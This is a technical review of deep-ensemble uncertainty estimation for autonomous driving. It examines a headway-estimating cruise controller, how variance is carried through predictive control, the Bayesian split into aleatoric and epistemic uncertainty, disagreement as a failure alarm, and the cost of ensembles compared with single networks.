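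Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, dealt with the same problem when they compared collision warnings on nuScenes. Their 6,019 frames came from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenes, because frames from one scene are strongly correlated. The headway test has a sample size of one if its data are grouped the same way.

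In the second test, the controller drove a simulated car behind a lead car. Li and colleagues set the lead car's speed using 56 profiles from High-D, a set of recordings of 110,500 vehicles on German motorways, and chose profiles with a lot of braking and accelerating. Each case began with the following car 5 m behind and closing at 5 m/s, one second from a collision. The following car got back to a safe distance within four seconds. For most of the simulated time, it was more than four seconds from a collision at current speeds, and most of the moments below two seconds came from the dangerous start.

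These cases test the braking more than the error bars. The lead car and weather were the same as in training, and every run started at close range, where the lead car is easy to see. No controller could have met the chance constraint at the start, because even with full braking at 6 m/s² and a lead car at constant speed, the gap would be 3 m after one second and reach 15 m only after about 2.8 seconds. Any controller that brakes hard when it is too close might have done as well.

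The third test was a single run in unfamiliar conditions. A large red fire truck replaced the small black sedan, and heavy rain at sunset replaced the clear noon sky. The starting gap and the lead vehicle's speed profile matched an earlier run with the sedan. The total variance became large, and the car slowed below its set speed.

This behaviour is what we would expect if the engineer were right, and it is the paper's best evidence for the engineer's case. Still, the variance may not have been the only cause. A fire truck looks bigger than a sedan at the same distance, so networks trained only on the sedan could underestimate the gap, which would also make the car slow down. Repeating the run with the standard deviation held at its usual value would separate the two explanations.

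The other tests lack the same comparison. Li and colleagues report no results for a single network, a fixed margin or a controller that ignores the variance. The complete system drove acceptably in simulation, but these runs don't show how much the ensemble contributed.

### Carrying the variance forward

The cameras measure the current gap, but the constraint applies to the gap one, two and three seconds from now. To predict those gaps, the controller needs the speed difference between the cars. It subtracts the previous distance estimate from the newest one, allows for its own car's acceleration in between, and assumes the lead car will hold its speed.

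Suppose the two estimates are one second apart and have independent errors, each with variance s². The speed difference then has a variance of 2s². To get the variance of the gap one second ahead, Li and colleagues add the variances of the distance and the speed difference, which gives 3s². Repeating their calculation gives 7s² after two seconds and 17s² after three.

Adding variances is valid only if the errors are uncorrelated. Here they are correlated, because the newest distance estimate is used to calculate both the gap and its rate of change. Suppose that estimate is 1 m too long and the previous one, made a second earlier, is correct. The controller then overestimates the gap by 1 m and its rate of change by 1 m/s, so its predicted gap is 2 m too long after one second, 3 m after two and 4 m after three.

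Apart from known terms, the predicted gap after i seconds is

(1 + i) × newest estimate − i × previous estimate,

so its variance is [(1 + i)² + i²] s², or 5, 13 and 25 times s².

The published calculation also contains an error in the other direction. It increases the variance of the speed difference from 2s² to 4s² and then 10s², even though the error in a constant speed difference never changes. The two mistakes partly cancel out. With independent errors, the violation rates that Li and colleagues set at 20%, 40% and 60% would be about 26%, 43% and 58%. This makes little difference at such loose rates, but with a target of 5%, the true rate one second ahead would be 10%.

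All of this assumes that each new image brings an independent error. If the errors in successive estimates have a correlation r, the variance after i seconds falls by 2r × i(i + 1) × s². The table gives the results as multiples of s².

| Seconds ahead | Published calculation | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
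| 2 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 25 | 13 | 3.4 | 1 |

A constant error cancels out of the speed difference, so the gap's variance does not grow. At a correlation of 0.5, the published figures happen to be exactly right for the first two seconds. At higher correlations they are too large, which widens the margin in the first two seconds but loosens it in the third.

Persistent errors are also more dangerous than independent ones because they affect every new plan. An independent error affects a plan for half a second, and the next image usually corrects it. With persistent errors, an allowed violation rate of 20% could mean that the vehicle follows too closely for the whole of one drive in five, instead of occasionally on every drive. A camera network's errors probably have both a lasting part, from the light and the look of the vehicle ahead, and a part that changes from frame to frame.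 Anyone with a recording of true and estimated headways could measure how strongly errors correlate between frames, but Li and colleagues don't report this.

The time between the two images also matters. Independent errors of 1 m in images one second apart give an error of about 1.4 m/s in the speed difference. If the images were a tenth of a second apart, the error would be 14 m/s, making the estimate useless for control.

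Combining the published variances with the allowed violation rates gives the mean gap that the controller requires:

| Standard deviation of each estimate | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 16.5 m | 15.7 m | 14.0 m |
| 2 m | 17.9 m | 16.3 m | 12.9 m |
| 4 m | 20.8 m | 17.7 m | 10.8 m |

The first column explains how a larger variance can slow the car down behind a fire truck. The last column runs the other way.

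Tightening the violation rate to 5% at every step would cause a different problem. With a standard deviation of 2 m, the required gap would be 20.7 m after one second, 23.7 m after two and 28.6 m after three. The last is longer than any headway in the training data, and the controller would be trying to keep the lead car at a distance its cameras cannot measure.

No version of the calculation includes what the other driver might do. If the lead car brakes at 2 m/s², the gap is shorter than predicted by 1 m after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three. Because the ensemble's variance describes only perception errors, the controller has to plan again to account for the braking.

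*Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, by three of the same four researchers, carries the uncertainty forward by adding the half-widths of the intervals instead of the variances. If the two distance intervals are equally wide, the predicted intervals are 3, 5 and 7 times as wide after one, two and three seconds. However the errors are correlated, all the later intervals contain the true distance as long as both starting intervals do and the lead car holds its speed.

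This also gives one probability for the whole plan instead of a separate one for each second. If each starting interval has 90% coverage, the whole plan is safe with a probability of at least 80%. The resulting intervals are somewhat wider than they would be if errors were independent, in which case the standard deviation would grow only 2.2, 3.6 and 5 times. The extra width seems reasonable for safe following, because the errors are probably not independent.

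### When the errors are not Gaussian

Even with the right variance, the margin formula assumes that the error is Gaussian with zero mean. If an engineer knows only the mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality still gives a safe margin, but a much larger one. A 20% violation rate requires a margin of 2 standard deviations instead of 0.84, and a 5% rate requires 4.4 instead of 1.645. Neither margin accounts for estimates that are consistently too long, which shift the centre of the interval.

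The follow-up paper acknowledges that the Gaussian assumption may not hold in complex environments. Niknejad (2025), in *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, found that it did not hold for a small robot that steered by camera. Its network's errors were biased and had heavy tails, meaning large errors were more common than under a Gaussian. A controller that kept the robot's possible positions within bounded sets clearly outperformed designs that assumed Gaussian noise.

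A controller can also do without a variance. In *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025) argue that errors in the perceived curve of a road have no reliable distribution. Their controller generates several plausible road shapes around the estimate and searches for one plan that stays on the road in all of them. In simulation, it kept the vehicle within the road's edges better than a controller that used only the single estimate. They offer no formal guarantee.

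A deep ensemble could supply such scenarios directly, with each member's estimate as one possible gap. For the truck with the long flatbed, the controller would then have to plan for a gap of either 15 m or 25 m. This would use the disagreement between members, but the controller would still need a margin for the noise that each member predicts.

### Other planners that use an ensemble's spread

The closest parallel to the cruise controller is a robot that moves among pedestrians. In *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, Nayak and Eskandarian (2025) used three networks to forecast each pedestrian's path over the next few seconds. They passed the total variance to a model predictive controller and compared three ways of using that variance.

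A *hard constraint* enlarges the space around each pedestrian by one standard deviation and keeps the robot out of it. A *control barrier function* also limits how fast the robot may use up its remaining clearance. The third method was a chance constraint like the one in the cruise controller. The results are averages over five simulated runs among recorded pedestrians:

| Method | Path length (m) | Time (s) | Closest approach (m) | Success rate |
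|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 38.1 | 20.0 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Control barrier function | 16.8 | 10.8 | 1.03 | 100% |
| Chance constraint | 19.4 | 21.6 | 2.25 | 60% |

The chance constraint kept the robot furthest from people but failed in two of five runs, presumably because the robot ran out of time. The networks were the same in every run, so these differences come from how the controller used their variance. An engineer who passes the total variance straight to a planner still has to choose how the planner will use it. Five runs are too few to show which method is best in general.

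Nayak and Eskandarian also compared planning with and without the variance, a comparison that is missing for the cruise controller. The robot hit a pedestrian when the planner treated the forecasts as exact, but stayed at least 0.92 m away when the planner used the variance. This is good evidence that the robot needed some margin. It is less clear that the margin had to come from an ensemble, because they did not test a fixed one.

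Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured the benefit of a simple braking rule in Carla. Their planner, a single network, generates 128 candidate paths from random noise, and the car brakes if the variance of the speeds implied by those paths exceeds a threshold. The planner is not a deep ensemble, but it uses the spread in a similar way.

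In towns that the network had not trained on, the rule raised the overall driving score by 1.7% and prevented one collision with a vehicle per 20 km. On a second set of routes, with denser traffic, it reduced vehicle collisions from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the score did not improve because the car ran out of time on more routes. Braking whenever the spread is large makes the car somewhat safer, but it also stops the car when it could have kept driving.

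A spread is useful to a controller only if it describes the quantity the controller has to limit, as the variance of a headway does when the constraint is on the headway. Xiong and colleagues tested a less direct use with planners that turn camera images into a path for the car. They trained five versions of each of two planners and tried four ways of turning their outputs into a collision warning. The only competitive method checked each version's planned path against that version's own forecast of the other vehicles and counted how many versions predicted a collision.

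Xiong and colleagues scored the warnings by how often a plan that leads to a collision gets a higher risk score than one that doesn't. Guessing would score 50%. The vote scored 81.5% on one planner and 70.0% on the other. The same collision check on a single planner scored 78.6% and 71.6%, so five planners were not reliably better than one. On the first planner, they also tried MC dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off. The scatter in the planned paths' endpoints scored only 64.0%. Paths that end far apart can all be safe, and five planners can agree on a path that hits a car none of them detected.

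Other driving systems keep the two variances separate. The driving agent in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) has one threshold for the randomness of the outcome and another for the disagreement between its networks, and it switches to a simple backup policy if either value exceeds its threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also measures disagreement separately, as a sign that the agent has little experience of a situation. Its example of the other kind of uncertainty is a junction with a blocked view, where the agent cannot know whether a car is coming, however much experience it has.

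## The view that disagreement and predicted variance mean different things

An ensemble can produce the same total variance for a car half hidden by fog and a fire truck in a sharp photograph. Most of the variance for the car may be predicted variance, but if the training images contained no fire trucks, most of the variance for the fire truck has to come from disagreement. Some researchers therefore keep the two parts separate and want the self-driving car to react to them differently. They base this view on a Bayesian interpretation of ensembles.

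### A sample of plausible networks

In Bayesian statistics, training produces a *posterior*, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights. It favours settings that fit the training data and were plausible to begin with. The ideal prediction averages over every setting in proportion to its posterior probability. The epistemic uncertainty for an image is the variance of the distances that these settings predict. It is low when the training data are sufficient to make all the plausible settings predict about the same distance. The aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the variances that the settings predict, and it would remain even if the right weights were known.

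A deep ensemble has only about five settings of the weights. In *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, Hoffmann and Elster (2021) worked out the assumptions under which those five can represent the posterior. Programmers often add a penalty on large weights to the NLL, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Minimising the total maximises the posterior probability if the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Each trained network is then at a local peak of the posterior. If we replace the posterior with equally weighted spikes at those peaks, the Bayesian average becomes exactly the mixture that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed.

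Hoffmann and Elster call this approximation crude. A spike has no width, but settings close to a peak often fit the data almost as well, so they replaced each spike with a narrow Gaussian over only the last layer of weights that produce the estimate. The networks don't change, and a formula gives the width γ afterwards. For each network, this adds γ times the sum of the squared derivatives of the estimate with respect to those weights. If γ is 0.001 and the squared derivatives add up to 500, the epistemic variance grows by 0.5 m². The correction hardly changes the total when most of it is predicted variance, but it matters when disagreement is read on its own, because the uncorrected figure is too small.

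Even so, a few spikes can approximate the posterior better than one broad peak. Gustafsson and colleagues argue that the posterior of a neural network has many peaks and that training from different random starts is likely to find several. They tested this on their noisy sine curve, where the network is small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method of drawing weights from the posterior that they treat as the gold standard. They measured how far the predictions of faster methods were from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Ensembles came closer than MC dropout and two methods that collect weights from a deliberately noisy training run, with both 8 and 256 samples. The ranking was the same on a toy problem with two classes.

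This is decent evidence that an ensemble approximates the posterior of a tiny network, but nobody can run the same check on a large camera network.

### What more data does to each part

If the Bayesian reading is right, more training data should reduce member disagreement but leave predicted variance unchanged. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) tested this on depth estimation. They trained a network on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, a set of 400 training photographs with distances measured by a laser scanner. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with 50 runs of MC dropout, so the variance between runs takes the place of disagreement between members. They also tested the networks on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs.

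| Training data | Test data | Root mean squared error | Predicted variance | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

As the training set grew, the variance between runs fell by almost two thirds, while the predicted variance hardly changed. On the indoor photographs, the variance between runs rose and the predicted variance fell slightly. A system that relied on predicted variance alone would have been slightly more confident on these unfamiliar indoor scenes than on outdoor scenes like those in its training data.

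The variances change in the right directions, but their sizes are probably wrong. If they are in the same units as the errors, the two parts for the network trained on all the data add up to 3.3, but its average squared error was 15.0. An alarm threshold also has to be set separately for each trained system, because the network trained on a quarter of the data had a higher variance between runs on familiar photographs (7.73) than the one trained on all the data had on indoor photographs (4.87).

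Kendall and Gal's own results for class labels show aleatoric uncertainty rising on unfamiliar data, although they conclude that it does not. They trained a network to label every pixel in street scenes and tested it on the indoor photographs. The aleatoric measure more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, so it was still the better sign of an unfamiliar scene. Quadrupling the number of street scenes used for training did not lower the epistemic measure indoors, which went from 10.9 to 11.8. As with the fire truck, only relevant training data would lower it.

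### Keep a margin for noise, change the plan for disagreement

Suppose one image gives a predicted variance of 4.5 m² and a disagreement of 0.5 m², and another gives the reverse. The total is 5 m² in both cases, so a controller that receives only the total leaves the same margin. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same problem in classification. Every member may spread its probability evenly over all the classes, or each may put all its probability on a different class. The averages are identical, although the first case indicates an ambiguous image and the second indicates disagreement among the members.

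On the Bayesian reading, the controller should leave extra distance in the first image. Kendall and Gal found high predicted variance for distant points, reflective surfaces and object edges, all of which are common on the road. The networks were trained on many such cases, so their predicted variance has some basis in data, and the controller can use it to calculate how much distance to add.

Widening the margin works less well for the second image, because the networks are extrapolating both the distances and the variances they predict. Five members also give only a rough estimate of disagreement. The car can instead slow down, switch to a simpler driving policy or ask a human to take over. Its developers can save the image and collect more like it for the next round of training. The driving agent of Hoel and colleagues, described earlier, also treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

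### Disagreement as an alarm

Testing whether disagreement gives a useful warning is easier than testing whether it has the right size, because a warning only needs to appear before a failure and be absent otherwise. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested disagreement as a warning in networks that steer a simulated car around a track. The networks were trained on more than 32,000 camera images, all in sunshine. They predicted a steering angle from each image but no variance, so the test covers disagreement alone.

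The ensembles scored recordings of earlier runs containing 265 failures, mostly cases of a car leaving the track. Some runs were in extreme weather, such as snow at night, some were in milder rain, fog or snow, and others were in sunny weather with a deliberately faulty network driving the car. Grewal and colleagues set the alarm threshold from disagreement on normal sunny laps. They counted a failure as caught if the alarm went off in a given window one, two or three seconds beforehand. The table gives averages over those three windows and includes SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that checks how well a separate network can reconstruct the camera image.

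| Test | Five networks: failures caught | Five networks: correct alarms | Fifty networks: failures caught | Fifty networks: correct alarms | SelfOracle: failures caught | SelfOracle: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 100% | 42% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 72% |
| Moderate weather | 89% | 91% | 90% | 91% | 84% | 44% |
| Faulty driver | 92% | 100% | 93% | 98% | 57% | 65% |

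These are good results for such a simple signal. On average, five networks still caught 84% of failures three seconds in advance. The car was driving at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and could stop in 2.2 seconds at a deceleration of 6 m/s², so three seconds is enough for automatic braking, though it may be too little for a driver who isn't watching the road.

The abstract's claim that ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms overstates how well an ensemble of ordinary size performed. In extreme weather, more than half of the alarms from five networks were false, and SelfOracle did better on the paper's combined score. It took 50 networks to eliminate false alarms in those conditions. The threshold for five networks also allowed a false alarm in one of every thousand normal windows, or about one every 17 minutes with one-second windows.

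The weather tests are also easier than they look. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on sunny laps, so an alarm that switched on at the first sign of bad weather and stayed on would have scored perfectly. A rain sensor could do much the same. The runs with a faulty driver are better evidence, because the weather was familiar and the alarm had to respond to something other than weather. When a car drifts off the track, the road probably appears at angles that are rare in the training data.

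Recognising an unfamiliar place is closer to what disagreement should do under the Bayesian reading. In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five networks to predict the next three seconds of each road user's path from the previous three. They trained one ensemble on recordings from each of six intersections in China, the United States and Bulgaria, and tested every ensemble on all six.

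Prediction error rose sharply at a new intersection. On the Chinese recordings, the worst ensemble trained elsewhere had an average error more than three times that of the ensemble trained there. Disagreement rose along with the error. Among vehicles at the Chinese intersection, both were higher for those that ran a red or yellow light than for those that obeyed it. But Shao and colleagues didn't test an alarm, so we can't tell from their results how many of the bad predictions a threshold would catch. The more recent comparison by Xiong and colleagues, described earlier, was less encouraging because five planners were not reliably better than one at predicting collisions.

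### Errors that every member shares

The main weakness of disagreement is that it is calculated from the members' estimates alone, so it is the same wherever the lead car really is. We can see what it misses by rearranging the identity that relates the members' errors to the error of their average:

squared error of the average = average squared member error − disagreement.

In the earlier five-member example, the members' estimates average 20 m and their disagreement is 3.5 m². If the true headway is 21 m, the members' squared errors are 4, 0.25, 0, 2.25 and 16, which average 4.5 m². The squared error of the average is therefore 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 m². If the true headway is 14 m, the members' squared errors average 39.5 m², and the squared error of the average is 39.5 − 3.5 = 36 m². The disagreement is the same in both cases, although the average estimate is off by 1 m in the first and 6 m in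 the second.

To see when disagreement is the right size, split each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. Let the shared part have variance B and each member's own part variance V, with all the parts independent and zero on average. With M members, the expected values are

disagreement = (1 − 1/M) V

squared error of the average = B + V/M.

Averaging shrinks the members' own errors and leaves the shared error untouched, while disagreement contains only the own errors. For five members with an expected disagreement of 3.5 m², V is 4.375 m². Very different errors are compatible with that figure:

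| Relation between the members' errors | Shared variance (m²) | Expected disagreement (m²) | Expected squared error of the average (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| The truth scatters like a sixth member | 4.4 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Mostly shared | 36 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

If the errors of five members are independent, the disagreement is four times the squared error of the average, and adding all of it to the variance makes the interval too wide. The middle row shows the Bayesian reading, in which the members are draws from a correct posterior and the truth is as far from the centre as any member is. Disagreement then equals the squared error of the average for a large ensemble, but is a third too small for five members. The Bayesian argument therefore depends on whether the true answer looks like one more member of the ensemble, which the training procedure does not guarantee.

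In practice, members share much of their error. *JUCAL* notes that networks trained on the same dataset are not statistically independent once we treat the data as random. In Shao and colleagues' driving results at the six intersections, averaging five networks reduced the error by only 4% to 9%. It would have fallen by more than half if the networks' errors had been independent and zero on average. As a rough estimate from the formulas above, about four fifths or more of the squared error was common to all five networks.

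Some of that shared error is noise. If a driver could turn either way, no network can predict which, and the predicted variance is supposed to cover that uncertainty. Other shared errors come from the training data. Networks trained only on sedans may all underestimate the distance to a fire truck, and so agree with one another. If they have all learned to estimate distance from the height of a car's tail lights, a trailer with high lights could cause the same error in all of them. Their predicted variances were also learned from sedans, so neither disagreement nor predicted variance covers this error.

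Kendall and Gal open their paper with the fatal crash of May 2016, in which a driver assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that a system able to report high uncertainty might have avoided the crash. An ensemble could have reported high uncertainty only if at least some of its members had identified the trailer or predicted high uncertainty themselves, because members that all classified the trailer as sky would have agreed with each other.

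### The luck of the training run

The members of a standard deep ensemble share their training data, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of the training run. Epistemic uncertainty also comes from which examples happened to end up in the training set. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much an ensemble misses by ignoring this second source.

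They made many versions of the same dataset by giving every training example a random weight, then trained a separate ensemble on each version. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 versions. Variation within an ensemble came from the training run, and variation between ensembles came from the data. Because the tasks were all classification, they measured uncertainty with entropy instead of variance.

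| Task | Data part relative to training-run part | Share of the total missing without the data part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 10% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 23% |
| News articles | 0.37 | 27% |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 40% |

The last column follows from the one before it. An ordinary deep ensemble matched the training-run part well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94 on every task. Jain and Bates take this as a defence of ensembles, because ensembles capture the larger part of the epistemic uncertainty. They cite a similar finding for regression. Ensembles missed the largest share of epistemic uncertainty on the skin lesion task, which had only 900 training images. A driving dataset is much larger overall, but it may contain fewer than 900 images of fire trucks.

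Their result also supports the critics. Averaging removes the errors that differ between training runs. An average of five members keeps a fifth of the variance from these differences, and an average of 50 keeps almost none. The remaining errors come from the data and the network's design, and every member shares them. Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. If so, disagreement mostly measures error that the ensemble has already averaged away.

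I think the best defence of disagreement is that it tends to grow with the error in the members' average. When an image is unlike the training data, training does little to determine the answer, so the members' predictions differ more and their average is more likely to be wrong. That would explain why disagreement worked as an alarm in the driving tests, but it gives much less reason to trust the figure in square metres.

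### Two estimates that rise together

Other critics doubt that the two parts are separate signals. Mucsányi and colleagues found them strongly correlated on ImageNet. Similarly, Kendall and Gal trained networks to report only one kind of uncertainty and found that discarding the most uncertain pixels improved accuracy by nearly the same amount with either kind. They suggest that each kind partly makes up for the absence of the other.

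In the driving results, disagreement reflected ambiguity in the scene, although it is meant to measure gaps in the training data. Shao and colleagues found high disagreement for vehicles about to enter an intersection, which they explain by the many options the driver still has. More recordings wouldn't remove that ambiguity. Their networks had no variance output, and they name a better separation of the two kinds of uncertainty as future work. Predicted variance also mixes the two, because it includes the network's own misfit, as Nix and Weigend pointed out.

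Defenders can reply that disagreement and predicted variance should be somewhat correlated. Suppose a network has seen n similar images whose true distances scatter with variance σ². The best estimate is the average distance, which has variance σ²/n. With 100 images, that is 0.04 m² if the noise variance is 4 m², and 0.16 m² if it is 16 m². Noisier cases are harder to learn, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would rise with the noise.

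This reply works for distances but less well for the ImageNet result. Jain and Bates derive a formula for the epistemic uncertainty of labels when there is plenty of data. In the simplest case, with two classes and one unknown probability, the noise cancels out and the formula reduces to 1/(2n). This makes a strong correlation between the parts harder to explain, at least when entropy is the measure. For distances, dividing the disagreement by the predicted variance would also cancel the noise, since σ²/n divided by σ² is 1/n. An alarm based on that ratio might be less likely to go off in ordinary fog, although any error in the predicted variance would affect it.

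The correlation is compatible with Kendall and Gal's results, because more training data can lower the epistemic part across a whole dataset while the two parts still rise and fall together from image to image. But an alarm works on single images, so a car that slows down when ensemble members disagree will sometimes do so because of noise.

*CLEAR* (2025) notes that most work adds the two parts of the uncertainty in equal proportion, although either could be badly underestimated. Both *CLEAR* and *JUCAL* keep the parts distinct and scale each separately.

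### How the members are made to differ

Disagreement also depends on how engineers make the ensemble members differ. They can vary the starting weights, the training data or the design of the network, and each choice changes what the disagreement means.

The clearest comparison comes from medical imaging. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) studied networks that outline organs and other structures in scans. Researchers in that field often take a shortcut by reusing the five networks from *cross-validation*, a test procedure that splits the data into five parts and trains each network on a different four of them. Seven of the 14 papers the team checked called such a group a deep ensemble.

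They compared the shortcut of using cross-validation networks with five networks trained on all the data from different random starts, keeping the design and training schedule the same. The datasets were MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina, each outlined by several experts. Accuracy was about equal, but the deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, with average calibration errors of 16.7%, 18.3% and 17.9%, compared with 19.3%, 19.6% and 19.9% for the cross-validation networks. They were also slightly better at picking out the scans with poor outlines, but those differences were not statistically significant. On scans from other hospitals or with unusual features, neither kind was consistently better.

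The cross-validation networks had one advantage, which was that on two of the three datasets their uncertainty slightly better matched the places where the experts disagreed. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that leaving out different data partly imitates differences between experts. But it also gave each network 20% less training data, which could partly explain their worse calibration.

The choice could matter more for rare objects. Suppose all the pictures of fire trucks in a dataset come from one drive, and that drive falls into a single part of the split. One of the five cross-validation networks then trains without any fire trucks. That network may estimate a very different distance from the other four, which raises the disagreement even though the full dataset contains enough pictures to learn the distance. Five networks trained on everything would probably agree.

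Varying the training data between members has some theoretical support, because it includes the part of the uncertainty that Jain and Bates found missing. But members trained without some of the examples also tend to be worse, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found with bootstrap samples. Randomly weighting the examples, as Jain and Bates did, is a possible compromise because every network still trains on all of them.

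The six networks in Li and colleagues' headway ensemble differ in starting weights, training data and design. Networks with different designs may share fewer errors, so more of their error would show up as disagreement. But when these six disagree about a fire truck, the cause could be that the truck is unfamiliar, that one design is weak, or that one network was not trained on certain images. To find out which, Li and colleagues could train six copies of one design on all the images and compare their disagreement with the original ensemble's on the same frames.

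## The view that one network, or a cheaper ensemble, does as well

Jain and Bates's results suggest that disagreement mostly measures error the ensemble has already averaged away. If so, one better network might remove the same error without having to run five. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They agree that an ensemble beats its own members, but ask whether it has any advantage over a single larger network that is just as accurate.

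### One larger network against four smaller ones

Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. If one ensemble member gives "car" 90% and "truck" 10%, and another gives each 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.5, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction, 70% "car" and 30% "truck", has an uncertainty of 0.42. This is 0.08 above the members' average, and that difference is their disagreement.

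Researchers trained five copies each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar photographs. Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar ones, as earlier studies had found, but individual members were also less certain about them. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same whether the images were familiar or not. Once we know how uncertain the members are, their disagreement adds very little information about whether an image is unfamiliar.

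Abe and colleagues also conclude from this result that ensemble members are not true samples from the Bayesian posterior, because exact Bayesian inference does give more variance on unfamiliar data after the same adjustment.

Next they matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of similar design. They scored both with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected set of similar photographs. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new set, about what one would expect from two matched ensembles.

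For the Brier score, as for squared error, the ensemble's improvement over its average member exactly equals the members' disagreement. Images with high disagreement therefore tend to be those that a larger network would also handle better.

Abe and colleagues last tested robustness, plotting accuracy on unfamiliar images against accuracy on familiar ones for well over 200 single networks. A network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and the ensembles fell on the same trend line. On unfamiliar images, the ensembles were also no better calibrated than single networks that matched their calibration on familiar images. Mixing different designs in one ensemble, as Li and colleagues do in their headway ensemble, made no difference.

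This is a strong case against the idea that ensembles are robust in some special way, but a weaker case against using them. The large network matched the ensemble's performance but not its computing time. Abe and colleagues still call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and note that an equally good single network is not always easy to train.

### From labels to distances

The identity between member disagreement and the ensemble's improvement also holds for distance estimates, but the finding about unfamiliar images may not. A classifier's answer and its uncertainty come from the same probabilities, so its confidence drops when two classes have similar probabilities. A distance network has separate outputs for the mean and the variance, so on an unfamiliar image the mean can be badly wrong while the predicted variance stays small.

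When Kendall and Gal's depth networks were tested on indoor photographs, the variance between runs rose but the predicted variance did not. Disagreement therefore added information that the predicted variance lacked, unlike in the classifiers. This evidence is limited because the networks used MC dropout rather than a deep ensemble, and the variances are averages over whole datasets.

Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, trained a real ensemble of ten depth networks on one set of indoor scenes and tested it on 100 video sequences from another. The ensemble's advantage over one network was almost entirely in its variance. The share of pixels within 25% of the true depth was 68% for one network and 70% for the ensemble, but the NLL fell from 4.10 to 1.33. One measure of calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.17, but another only from 0.19 to 0.18.

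The single network was the same size as one ensemble member, and a larger network might be a fairer comparison. To close this gap, the larger network would have to learn a much better variance, because a slightly better distance estimate would not be enough. Jordahn and colleagues found that large networks can learn variances that are far too small, so extra size might make the result worse.

*probly* (2026), a benchmark of many uncertainty methods, found no single best method, but deep ensembles were consistently among the best across its tasks. An ensemble is therefore a sensible default when computing time is plentiful.

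### What an ensemble costs per frame

In a car, computing time is not cheap. A camera that records 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. Sudhakar and colleagues timed their networks on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles:

| Network design | Time for one network | Extra time for nine more | Memory for one network | Extra memory for nine more |
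|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-Monodepth2 | 27 ms | 252 ms | 138 MB | 1,245 MB |
| FastDepth | 12 ms | 112 ms | 16 MB | 143 MB |

With the larger design, one network runs within the latency budget, but ten take 279 ms, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 5.6 m. Memory use also grows in proportion to the number of networks, because a deep ensemble stores a complete set of weights for each member (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). Smaller tasks, such as the three-network headway estimate described earlier, need less time and memory.

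An ensemble does not have to run every member on every image. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia, 2023) describes a cascade for decisions such as whether to accept a prediction. The first member processes every image, and later members process only those whose uncertainty is close to the decision threshold. On ImageNet-scale data, this gave better uncertainty estimates than enlarging a single network, for the same computation. The improvements on unfamiliar data were also more reliable than those from a larger network, which counts against the view that one network does as well.

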